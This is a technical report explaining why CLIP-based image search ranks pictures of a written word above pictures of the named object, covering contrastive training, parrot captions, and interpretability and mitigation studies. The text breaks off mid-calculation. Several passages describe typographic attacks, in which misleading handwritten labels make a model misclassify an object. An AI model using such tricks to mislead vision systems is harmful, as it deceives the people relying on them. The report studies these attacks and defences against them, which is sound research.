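# Why CLIP image search ranks pictures of a word above pictures of the thing

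## How embedding search works and what goes wrong

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in early 2021, turns pictures and text into vectors, lists of numbers that a computer can compare. A search engine built on it can therefore find photographs from a typed description even if nobody has tagged them. Museums and archives are adopting it because their catalogue records are often incomplete or missing, as Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*. But CLIP also responds to writing visible in an image, so it can rank a picture of a word above pictures of the thing the word names.

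In a 2023 competition in visual word sense disambiguation, systems had to choose the picture that fits the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. Each system was given a short phrase and ten candidate images, one of them right (Raganato, Calixto and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 1*). *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (Dadas, 2023) describes a CLIP-based system that came third among 54 teams. Dadas reports that for the phrase "blue mood", CLIP gave its highest score to an image showing just the word "blue" on a blue background, and that CLIP tends to score an image highly when it contains one of the words in the phrase.

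Choosing among ten images for one text is a very small image search, so this is evidence from text-to-image search. However, it is a single example, and the winning image was blue as well as displaying "blue", so the colour and the writing both favoured it. The correct picture may also have scored badly because, as Dadas notes, CLIP has trouble with abstract subjects such as emotions and is biased towards the more common meaning of a word. Dadas does not count how often a written word decided the outcome.

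*Distillation of CLIP model and other experiments*, an engineering write-up that touches on building a search feature, reports a result that colour is less likely to explain. For the query "cat", CLIP scored images containing similar text above an image of a cat. The engineers distinguish "textual" from "semantic" similarity and remark that semantic similarity might be preferable for a search feature. This evidence too comes from a handful of images.

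### From a query to a ranked list

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding lie in one shared space. Solbakken's *Text-to-image search with Vespa* builds a working search engine with these embeddings and demonstrates it on 8,000 photographs.

The engine first runs every image in the gallery (the collection to search) through the image encoder. It does this once, ahead of time. In Solbakken's version each photograph becomes 512 numbers, and the index keeps those numbers and a file name but leaves out the picture. When somebody types a query, the text encoder turns it into another 512 numbers. The engine then looks for the stored image vectors that point in most nearly the same direction. Its measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the similarity score:

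$$s_j = \cos\theta_j = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the query embedding, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the embedding of image $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between them. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The engine sorts the images by $s_j$, highest first, and returns the top few. *Experimental Evaluation of Static Image Sub-Region-Based Search Models Using CLIP* (2025) describes how video search works the same way, with still frames in place of photographs.

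Comparing the query with every stored vector is too slow in a large collection, so search engines usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but can occasionally miss a good match. This does not explain the "blue mood" results, because there were only ten images to compare.

When a query arrives, the search engine has only one vector for each image. The encoder has already combined information from an object's shape and from any lettering on it into the same 512 numbers. The cosine similarity between that vector and the query's is a single number, which doesn't show how much of the match came from the lettering.

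Researchers commonly grade such engines by Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct image appears among the first k results. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses k values of 1, 5 and 10 for MS COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs. Each phrase in the SemEval task has one right picture, so Recall@1 is the share of phrases for which that picture came first (the organisers call it the hit rate). The organisers' plain CLIP baseline got 280 of the 463 English phrases right (60.48%), where blind guessing would get about 46. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.1% for plain CLIP on the same English test set.

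The remaining 40% or so can't simply be attributed to reading, because the organisers deliberately filled the candidate sets with pictures of a word's other meanings and of related things. For "bank erosion", one of the wrong candidates is a piggy bank. A miss like that lowers Recall@1 exactly as much as one caused by lettering. Recall@1 also stays perfect when a picture of the bare word ranks second, just behind the right photograph, so it doesn't always reveal the lettering problem.

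### What the training rewards

The two encoders produce comparable vectors because OpenAI trained them together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and fed them to the model in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model was trained to match each image in a batch with its text. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are correct, so each batch had more than a billion wrong pairings.

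The contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two halves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

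In these formulas $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the score of a real pair, and $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1. When the real pair scores well above the alternatives, the fraction is close to 1 and its negative logarithm is close to 0. A real pair that scores below the alternatives adds a large amount to the loss.

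The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how strongly differences between cosines count. Training adjusts it along with the model's weights. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. A search engine can ignore the temperature because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

The first half of the loss takes one image and compares $N$ texts. The second half takes one text and compares $N$ images, as a search engine does, so the objective trains CLIP for search. But the loss depends on pictures and captions only through the cosines between their vectors. It falls whenever an image's vector moves closer to its own caption's vector relative to the others, whatever feature of the picture caused the move. When a caption repeats words visible in its image (a parrot caption), CLIP can lower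 the loss either by reading those words or by recognising the object.

### Four images for the query "violin"

"Violin" is a clearer example than "blue mood" because the written word looks nothing like the instrument. Suppose a teacher wants a picture of a violin for a worksheet, and the gallery has four candidates.

| Image | Shows a violin | Displays the word | Use to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
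| A violin | Yes | No | Yes |
| A violin labelled "violin" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shoe labelled "violin" | No | Yes | No |
| The bare word "violin" on a blank background | No | Yes | No |

The teacher would be happy with either photograph of the instrument at the top. The labelled shoe and the bare word are both word-only images, meaning they display the query word without showing the thing. This report uses "query-word shortcut" to mean ranking an image high because it displays the query's words, not because it shows what they describe. An engine that puts the shoe or the bare word first because of its writing has taken this shortcut.

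The "because" in that definition makes the labelled violin hard to judge. The photograph belongs near the top, but part of its score may come from the label, and the results page doesn't show whether it does. To find out, one has to score the same photograph with and without the label and compare the two scores.

An image of the bare word should outscore the labelled shoe, because the shoe's shape goes into the vector along with the lettering, while a blank background contributes little that conflicts with the word. This is a guess, and a given model may behave otherwise.

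### When the word is what the user wants

If the person typing "violin" is a designer collecting hand-lettered signs, the picture of the word becomes a good result and the plain photograph of a violin becomes a poor one, even though the images and their scores stay the same.

People often search for film posters, logos and book covers by the words printed on them. *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP returned the right poster as its first result for a film title. The paper calls CLIP's success with posters perhaps surprising, since titles are short and often have little to do with what a poster depicts. But posters usually include the title, so CLIP may well succeed partly by reading it.

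Packaged goods are similar. Two bottles of the same shape may differ only in the label, and showing a brand mostly means showing its name. *STARE* (Tokura, Korekata and colleagues, 2026) is about robots that fetch everyday objects, and it argues that people naturally refer to objects by labels, signs and packaging. One of its sample instructions asks for the toothpaste on the shelf where a particular brand of witch hazel stands. The system adds a bonus to the cosine score when a name in the instruction also occurs in the text that OCR (optical character recognition, software that transcribes text in images) finds in the picture. Deliberately rewarding word matches is sensible for this task.

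Google Photos lets users choose which kind of match they want. According to Google's help page, a query in quotation marks finds exact text, including text within photos, while a query without them returns a wider range of results. The feature dates from June 2025, when Android Authority's *You can now search your Google Photos library for images* (2025) reported it. A basic CLIP engine does not offer this choice. It turns "violin" into the same vector for the teacher and the designer, so whether the shortcut is an error depends on what the user meant. A test that counted every word match as an error would penalize an engine even when it found the poster the user wanted.

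### Classification compares texts, search compares images

Most research on writing that misleads CLIP concerns classification, where the model has to name what a picture shows. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described the typographic attack, in which misleading writing added to an image or object makes a model misjudge what it shows. According to OpenAI's announcement, photographs of handwritten text were often enough, and the attack needed only pen and paper. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple with a note reading "iPod" for an iPod. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still finds the weakness in CLIP models, and *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten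 attacks cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

Those findings do not carry over directly to search. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds one image and a list of candidate labels, usually in the form "a photo of a violin", and picks the label with the highest cosine. One image stays fixed while the texts vary. In search the query stays fixed and the images vary. A grid of scores, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the difference visible:

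| | "violin" | "shoe" |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe labelled "violin" | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Photograph of a violin | 0.30 | 0.15 |

CLIP classifies an image by comparing the scores in that image's row. The shoe labelled "violin" scores higher for "violin" than for "shoe", so CLIP misnames it and the attack succeeds. Search instead ranks all the images by their scores in the query's column. For the query "violin", the real photograph of a violin still comes first, so the user notices nothing wrong at the top of the list.

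The opposite can also happen. If the labelled shoe's score for "shoe" rose to 0.29 and the violin photograph's score for "violin" fell to 0.26, CLIP would name both pictures correctly, but a search for "violin" would return the shoe first. The violin photograph might score that low if the instrument were small or half hidden.

If something about an image raises its similarity to every text equally, it doesn't change how texts rank for that image, but it does lift the image above others when images are ranked for a text. Dadas found images with high similarity to many different phrases and subtracted a penalty from their scores.

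In *Language-Biased Image Classification* (2022), Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues printed words in red across the middle of photographs and checked whether CLIP's label for each picture changed. It changed in 73.97% of cases when the words named ordinary object categories, and in 92.77% when they named broader ones. The candidate labels stayed the same throughout, so the added writing must have changed the image embeddings, which search also uses. But each test compared one picture with a list of labels, whereas search compares one query with many pictures. The results therefore don't show where a shoe labelled "violin" would rank among pictures of violins.

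## Why CLIP's image encoder reads

CLIP learned to read as a by-product of matching pictures with captions. The best-studied explanation is that web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it could read.

OpenAI has not published CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so researchers have tested this explanation on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, was trained on it.

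### Captions that repeat the picture

Lin, He and colleagues, in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, a paper from the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, ran an OCR model called DeepSolo over all 1,985,284,122 images. It found writing in 54.60% of them. They then compared the words of each caption, $C$, with the words that the software had found in the image, $O$:

$$\text{share of caption words visible} = \frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

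The share is the number of distinct words that appear in both the caption and the image, divided by the number of distinct words in the caption. One caption in the collection is "Everton Mints 150g Jar". If the label on the jar read only "Everton Mints", the share would be two words out of four, or 0.5.

Across the collection, 15.42% of caption words also appear in the image, counting only exact matches. Among images that contain writing, the figure is 28.24%. OCR software often gets a letter wrong, which prevents an exact match, so Lin and colleagues also counted words that differ by only a few letters. That roughly doubles both figures, to 30.46% and 55.79%. The true share probably lies in between, because exact matching probably misses real repeats and loose matching can pair different words that look alike.

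About 61% of the images with writing share at least one exact word with their caption, but that word may be only "the" or "of", because the published matching procedure has no step that excludes such words. The share of caption words that also appear in the image is a better measure of overlap.

Captions repeat words shown in many kinds of picture, including posters, book covers, advertisements and slides. Lin and colleagues sorted the collection into 100 groups of similar-looking images, and every group contained some with writing. Pictures full of words from their own captions dominated the 5% of pairs that CLIP scored highest.

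LAION's compilers used CLIP to select this collection, discarding pairs that OpenAI's model scored below 0.28. A model that already responds to writing would tend to keep pairs whose caption and lettering agree. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin et al., 2023 preprint) therefore also examines CC12M, whose compilers used fixed rules and no CLIP model. In CC12M, 37.06% of images contain writing, and 6.21% of caption words appear in the image by exact matching (16.75% by loose matching). Parrot captions therefore occur without CLIP filtering, though less often. CC12M's rules may account for some of the difference, so it can't be attributed to CLIP's filter alone.

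### Why the loss rewards reading

Suppose a training batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs contains 200 book covers. Recognising that a picture shows a book narrows the choice to 200 captions, all of which probably name a book, while reading the title usually identifies the right one. So reading lowers the contrastive loss far more here than recognising the object does.

Even a small rise in the cosine matters, because at the cap on $1/\tau$ the loss multiplies each cosine by 100 before exponentiating it. Take an image whose real caption has exactly as much exponentiated score as all the wrong captions together. Its fraction in the loss is 0.5, and it adds $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Now let the encoder pick up a word from the title, and let that raise the cosine with the real caption by 0.03 and leave the others alone. The real caption's exponentiated score grows by a factor of $e^{3}\approx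 20$:

$$\frac{20}{20+1}\approx 0.95, \qquad -\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The image's contribution to the loss falls by more than 90%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation uses CLIP's loss function.

Reading the lettering in a picture doesn't help the encoder if the caption doesn't mention it. For example, a watermark on a beach photograph doesn't help match the photograph to the caption "sunset in Portugal", and may pull it towards the wrong caption. What the encoder learns should therefore depend on how often captions repeat visible words, not only on how much writing the pictures contain.

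### Painting the words out

To see how much the writing in an image contributes to its score, Lin and colleagues painted over the areas where the OCR software had found text, filling them in from the surrounding pixels. They then scored each image against its unchanged caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version of CLIP. Because painting over any part of a picture damages it, they ran a control in which they painted over areas positioned where other images had text.

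| Image | Mean CLIP score with its caption |
|---|---|
| No writing in the original | 0.3223 |
| Writing left in place | 0.3358 |
| All writing painted out | 0.2974 |
| Control for the row above: random areas painted out | 0.3260 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted out | 0.2993 |
| Control for the row above: random areas painted out | 0.3341 |

Painting out all the writing lowers the mean score by 0.0384. The control's score falls by 0.0098, so about a quarter of the drop could come from damage to the image alone. The remaining 0.0286 is close to the 0.03 in the invented example above.

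In the last two rows, painting out only the words that the caption repeats leaves the score 0.0348 below its control, even though this covers less of the picture. Most of the effect therefore comes from words that match the caption rather than from the presence of lettering alone.

The control is imperfect because a random patch may land on the object when the lettering sat on an empty background, or the other way round. Scores also varied a good deal around the averages, and some images scored higher once their writing was gone. The preprint's example is a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, which has little to do with what the caption describes. Bigger lettering didn't usually mean a higher score, and small text could dominate a score too.

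Like search, this experiment holds the text fixed and changes the image. But Lin and colleagues used web captions, many of them titles or product names, rather than typed queries, and they compared average scores rather than ranking a gallery.

### Pictures of bare words

Lin and colleagues also made images of a single word on a blank background. They took up to 400,000 of the most frequent words from the captions, drew each in four combinations of black, white and grey, and measured the cosine similarity between the picture and the typed word. Longer words scored higher. Rarer words scored slightly higher, perhaps partly because they tend to be longer. Scores for two-word phrases fell once the text became very long, and the researchers suspect that CLIP recognizes writing word by word.

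The preprint gives several models' average scores and their accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. DataComp in the table is another web collection, used here unfiltered.

| Model | Training pairs | Score for a bare word | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
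| CLIP trained on DataComp, large | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp, medium | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| CLIP trained on LAION images without detected text | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |

With OpenAI's CLIP, a picture of a bare word matches that word at 0.317 on average, close to the 0.3223 in the earlier table for LAION images without writing and their whole captions. The two tests use different kinds of text, and LAION's filter had already removed the low-scoring captions. Still, the result shows that a word on a blank background can score in the same range as ordinary pictures.

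Lin and colleagues trained the model in the last row after discarding every image in which the OCR software found text. It had much less training data than CLIP or OpenCLIP, which might by itself explain a weaker response to writing. The medium DataComp model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on about as many pairs, and its score for a bare word is still far higher, at 0.268. But Lin and colleagues also selected their images for a high CLIP score and for looking good, so the missing text isn't the only difference. Comparing raw cosines across models is also risky because each model's scores have their own range.

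### Training on more and fewer parrot captions

Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only which pairs went into training. They drew sets of three million pairs from LAION-2B and trained a new CLIP model on each, using the same training recipe. The table gives results for ViT-B, a common size of image encoder.

| Three million training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.1% |
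| No writing in any image | 16.2% |
| Writing in every image | 5.2% |
| Writing in every image, but no word shared with the caption | 13.2% |
| At least 30% of caption words visible in the image | 2.9% |
| All caption words visible in the image | 1.3% |

All these accuracies are low because three million pairs is very little training data for CLIP. The fourth row is the most important result. It shows that a model can learn from images that all contain writing and still do as well as one trained on random pairs, provided that the captions don't repeat the writing. When the captions repeat it, the model learns very little about objects. With twelve million pairs, the first three rows are in the same order, at 31.4%, 37.0% and 12.9%.

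The model trained only on images with writing, however, matched bare words to their text better than the models trained on random or text-free images. The models trained on more parrot captions gave higher scores to a million real images whose scores depended heavily on such captions, and lower scores to a million images without writing. BLIP, another image-text model, showed a similar trade-off in retrieval.

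Raising the share of repeated words further did not keep improving the models' reading. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions made up entirely of visible words tend to be short. They got models that read better by choosing pairs whose scores dropped most when the words were painted out of the image. Counting repeated words therefore gives only a rough measure of how much a pair improves a model's reading.

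### Newer models

Lin and colleagues studied models from 2021 to 2023. Developers have since changed both the training data and the loss. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, replaces CLIP's comparison across the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of each image-text pair. A matching word in the image still helps with that classification, so there is no obvious reason the new loss would stop a model from reading.

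Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 with the Stroop task from psychology, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. They made 90 such images, for example the word "red" in blue, and compared each with ten sentences of the form "The text is written in red color". CLIP picked the right ink colour about 20% of the time and SigLIP 2 5–6%, while guessing would get 10%. When the sentences were about the word instead, CLIP was right 97.8% of the time and SigLIP 2 always.

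Both models could have failed because they see colour badly, but a further test is evidence against that for CLIP. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense but kept the font, size, position and ink the same, CLIP chose the ink colour about 78% of the time. The readable word had been drawing it towards the sentence that contained the same word. This is very similar to the query-word shortcut, although the task was classification rather than search.

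*SCAM* (2025), a test using photographs of objects with misleading written labels, gives a different impression of the first SigLIP generation. Several SigLIP models named the object correctly in 84–89% of the photographs. ViT-L/14 models, which are comparable in size, scored 62.53% when trained on LAION-2B and 57.71% when trained on the data of MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's collection. Without the misleading labels, all of these models were right about 99% of the time.

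These results needn't conflict. The Stroop images contain only a word, while the *SCAM* photographs also show an object. A model can read well and still give more weight to an object when one is present. The two tests also used different generations of SigLIP. In image search, a picture of the bare word "violin" is like the Stroop images, and the labelled shoe is like the *SCAM* photographs.

*SCAM* provides rough, mixed evidence on whether filtering training data by CLIP score makes models read text in images more strongly. Among ViT-L/14 models trained on data from the same large web pool, the one trained only on pairs with high CLIP scores got 57.62%, while the one trained on the unfiltered pool got 74.68%. This difference fits the idea, but a third model, trained on data filtered with LAION's rules, got 74.94%, and those rules also include a CLIP-score cutoff. The strictness of the filter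 and the CLIP model used for scoring may matter more than whether the data is filtered by CLIP score at all.

Comparable tests of Meta's newer models, Perception Encoder and Meta CLIP 2, are hard to find, so it isn't safe to assume that they read text as much as the 2021 model or as little as the first SigLIP models.

### Reading without captions

An image encoder can also learn about writing without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that models trained on images alone get better at tasks involving text and charts when more of their training images contain text.

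Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether such models also learn what words mean. They wrote each of 1,561 words, names and made-up words on the same 96 photographs. They took each image's vector, subtracted the vector of a matching image with a scrambled texture in place of the letters, and averaged the differences for each word. In the two largest versions of DINOv3, an image-only model from Meta, the capital's name was among the ten words nearest the country's name for 60% of the countries, compared with 55% in CLIP. The share was far lower in smaller DINOv3 models and almost zero in the older DINOv2.

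This weakens the claim that the ability to read comes only from parrot captions, but an image-only model has no text encoder, so its vectors can't be compared with a typed query. In CLIP, contrastive training brings the vector of a written "violin" close to the vector of the typed word, and parrot captions directly encourage this match because they repeat the text in the image.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

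Goh and colleagues were the first to look inside the encoder, in a study of RN50x4, an early version of CLIP. A neuron in such a network is a unit that outputs one number for each image, and researchers can learn what it responds to by finding the images that make the number large. According to OpenAI, one neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. The researchers called such units multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to both a person's face and their written name.

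Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By adding text that activated this neuron to a picture of a dog, the researchers could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Because they changed the picture rather than the neuron, the result doesn't show how much of the error passed through that neuron. It does suggest how CLIP could confuse a word with a thing, since later steps have less information to distinguish the two if both produce the same signal.

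RN50x4 is a convolutional network, whereas most of the later studies examine vision transformers. Finding a spider neuron in RN50x4 doesn't guarantee that the model behind a given search engine has one.

### Separating spelling from meaning

The query "violin" could match a picture of the word for two reasons. The encoder might recognise the string of letters, or it might place the written word near real violins because it has learned what the word means. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reports evidence of both.

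To test whether the image encoder connects written words with their meanings, the researchers used it without the text encoder. They had it match a photograph of, say, a playground with a picture of the word "playground" among pictures of all the other category names. It chose correctly for 15.58% of photographs in a collection of 365 kinds of place and for 10.58% in ImageNet. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. When they gave CLIP the category names as typed text instead, it got 37.25% and 56.72%, which suggests that the image encoder links written words to the things they name, but fairly loosely.

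To test spelling, they typed 20,000 words and looked for the matching pictures of words. The right picture came first for 91.46% of real words. It also came first for 79.19% of random letter strings, which CLIP had almost certainly never seen. CLIP can therefore match a query to lettering without relying on the word's meaning. The test was true text-to-image search, but the gallery held only pictures of writing, so no photograph of a thing competed with a picture of its name.

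Gjølbye and colleagues' comparison also suggests that CLIP and SigLIP 2 group written words more by spelling than by meaning. In CLIP, the nearest neighbours of the written word "porsche" include "porch", "perch" and "epoch", whereas in the larger DINOv3 models the nearest is "ferrari". For SigLIP 2, the ten nearest neighbours included a word that differed by one letter in 94.7% of cases, and a synonym in only 6.0%. The researchers compared vectors taken from just before the step that maps an image into the space it shares with text, so the embeddings that search uses may be arranged somewhat differently.

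Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to pull the two abilities apart. They left CLIP as it was and trained a matrix $W$ to apply to its finished embeddings. A search engine using it would compute

$$s_W = \frac{(W\mathbf{t})\cdot(W\mathbf{v})}{\lVert W\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert W\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the query and image embeddings as before. Their "forget to spell" matrix reduces each vector from 512 numbers to 256. Training pulled a photograph towards the same photograph with a word written on it, and pushed pictures of words away from their spelling. A second term in the loss, $\lVert I-WW^{\mathsf T}\rVert$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, kept the rows of $W$ close to perpendicular and of length one. Without that term, accuracy on ImageNet collapsed.

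| Test | CLIP | CLIP with "forget to spell" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an ImageNet photograph | 56.72% | 50.37% |
| Same photograph with another word written on it | 33.04% | 40.62% |
| Match a picture of a real word to its text | 76.27% | 1.39% |

The matrix removes nearly all of CLIP's ability to match written words and lowers ordinary recognition accuracy by about six percentage points. Although it was trained only on computer-drawn text, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with real misleading notes. With an opposite "learn to spell" matrix that kept just 64 numbers, CLIP matched 91.89% of real words but identified almost no objects.

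Spelling and appearance thus lie largely in different directions of CLIP's space. A little algebra shows why a search engine confuses them anyway. If the rows of $W$ are exactly perpendicular and of length one, $P=W^{\mathsf T}W$ picks out the part of a vector that $W$ keeps, and the dot product splits in two:

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v} = (P\mathbf{t})\cdot(P\mathbf{v}) + (\mathbf{t}-P\mathbf{t})\cdot(\mathbf{v}-P\mathbf{v})$$

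The first term compares mostly what the image shows, and the second compares what "forget to spell" removes, including most of the spelling. Ordinary cosine search adds the two terms, so a picture of the word "violin" can score high enough on the second to offset a low score on the first.

### The attention heads that carry text

The matrix acts on the finished embedding, so it can't show where in the encoder the reading happens. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched OpenCLIP's vision transformers for the location. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and gives each one a vector. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches over many layers and becomes the image's embedding. It collects this information through attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the patches and adds a weighted mixture of their contents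 to the class token.

Hufe and colleagues wrote a wrong label at a random spot on each of many photographs. After every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and one the written label. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the label was scarce in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the label classifier was more than 99% accurate in all five models tested.

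They next looked for the heads responsible. Using 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom, they measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the ones containing text:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$. Most heads did not weight the text more heavily than the rest of the image. In ViT-B, a few heads had far higher shares than the others, all in the second half of the network. The label classifier improved sharply only after those layers. The head with the highest share was also more active on some unaltered photographs. Hufe and colleagues inspected those photographs and found watermarks and copyright notices.

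An attention head may attend to text without passing anything on, so the researchers tested the effect of switching heads off. Starting with the heads that gave the largest share of their attention to text, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change if it made the model more resistant to misleading labels. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full percentage point. In ViT-B, switching off 8 of 144 heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading labels from 46.94% to 66.84%, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. In the largest model, switching off 26 of 576 heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading labels from 61.90% to 78.64%.

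The researchers also varied how much of the class token's attention in the selected heads went to itself and how much went to the patches. The more attention went to the patches, the more often CLIP chose the written label over the pictured object. This suggests that these heads contribute to the effect.

Liu, Ye and colleagues also found such heads, using a different method, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). They broke each head's output into many features and looked at which images activated each one. Some features responded to images that looked alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while others responded to images with nothing in common but their lettering. They picked out the heads dominated by the second kind and cut them off from the patches. On Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs, average accuracy across five models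 rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 81.5% to 80.5%.

The two groups can't have found exactly the same heads, because Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, and the head with the highest text share in Hufe and colleagues' ViT-B is about halfway through. Information about writing probably passes through several heads in turn, and blocking it at different points has a similar effect. Both groups measured classification, so it is unknown how far these changes would push a word-only image down a list of search results.

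These heads also don't account for all of CLIP's reading. Hufe and colleagues gave their altered models cropped pictures of words and a short list of possible readings for each. ViT-B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 25%, but the largest model still chose the right word 54% of the time, down from about 75%. Some of the writing must therefore reach the embedding through parts they left switched on.

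## How a small gain in similarity changes the ranking

A word written in a picture may raise the picture's similarity score by only a few hundredths. This moves the picture above a real photograph only if the photograph would have led by less than that without the writing.

### When a word outweighs a photograph

Split the score of image $j$ into a visual part $v_j$, the score it would get without its writing, and a gain $g_j$ from the writing:

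$$s_j = v_j + g_j$$

Let $p$ be a violin photograph with no writing in it, so that $g_p = 0$, and let $w$ be a word-only image. For the query "violin", the engine ranks $w$ above $p$ when

$$v_w + g_w > v_p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g_w > v_p - v_w$$

For a labeled object to outrank a photograph of the thing searched for, the label must raise its score by more than the gap between the two images without the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for "violin" gives a clear photograph of a violin 0.27 and a photograph of a plain shoe 0.18. A label reading "violin" must add more than 0.09 to put the shoe first. If the violin is half hidden and its photograph scores 0.22, the label only needs to add more than 0.04.

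Painting the matching words out of web images lowered their similarity scores by about 0.035 on average, so a gain of that size would change the order of two images only if their scores were already close. But that test used whole captions, and the gain may be larger when the written word is the entire query. Pictures showing only words had an average similarity of 0.317 to their own text. Lin and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.030, so a picture one standard deviation below average still scores 0.287.

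*CLIPping the Limits* (Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues, 2024) used the same version of CLIP to search 8,012 driving photographs for "snow", "fog", "rain" and "night". The similarity cut-off that best separated matching photographs from the rest was between 0.22 and 0.26, depending on the query. These were real text-to-image searches, although the gallery wasn't built to include pictures of bare words. An average picture of a bare word would easily score above all four cut-offs. It might still rank below the best photographs, because a cut-off marks the lower edge of the matching group.

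The additive model is a simplification. The encoder processes picture and lettering together, so the same word may add more on a plain wall than on a patterned dress, and a label can hide part of the object. The cosine also divides by the length of the image vector. If writing adds a component $\mathbf{u}$ to the vector $\mathbf{v}$, the new score is

$$\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

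When $\mathbf{u}$ makes the vector longer, dividing by that length also shrinks the visual part, so writing unrelated to the query can lower an image's score. Gjølbye and colleagues averaged over many photographs, so their averages don't show how much a word's effect varies between pictures.

### Fifty word-only images among five hundred violins

A search engine shows only the highest-scoring images, and a small difference between two groups' average scores matters much more among those images than in the middle of the range. For example, an invented gallery has 500 violin photographs and 50 word-only images. The photographs' scores for "violin" follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.015. The word-only images' scores have a mean of 0.29 and the same standard deviation. Everything else in the gallery scores too low to matter. These scores are in a plausible range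 because *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of about 0.30 for photographs from MS COCO and their captions.

To find what fills the first ten places, look for the score $t$ that ten images are expected to exceed:

$$500\,Q\!\left(\frac{t-0.27}{0.015}\right)+50\,Q\!\left(\frac{t-0.29}{0.015}\right)=10$$

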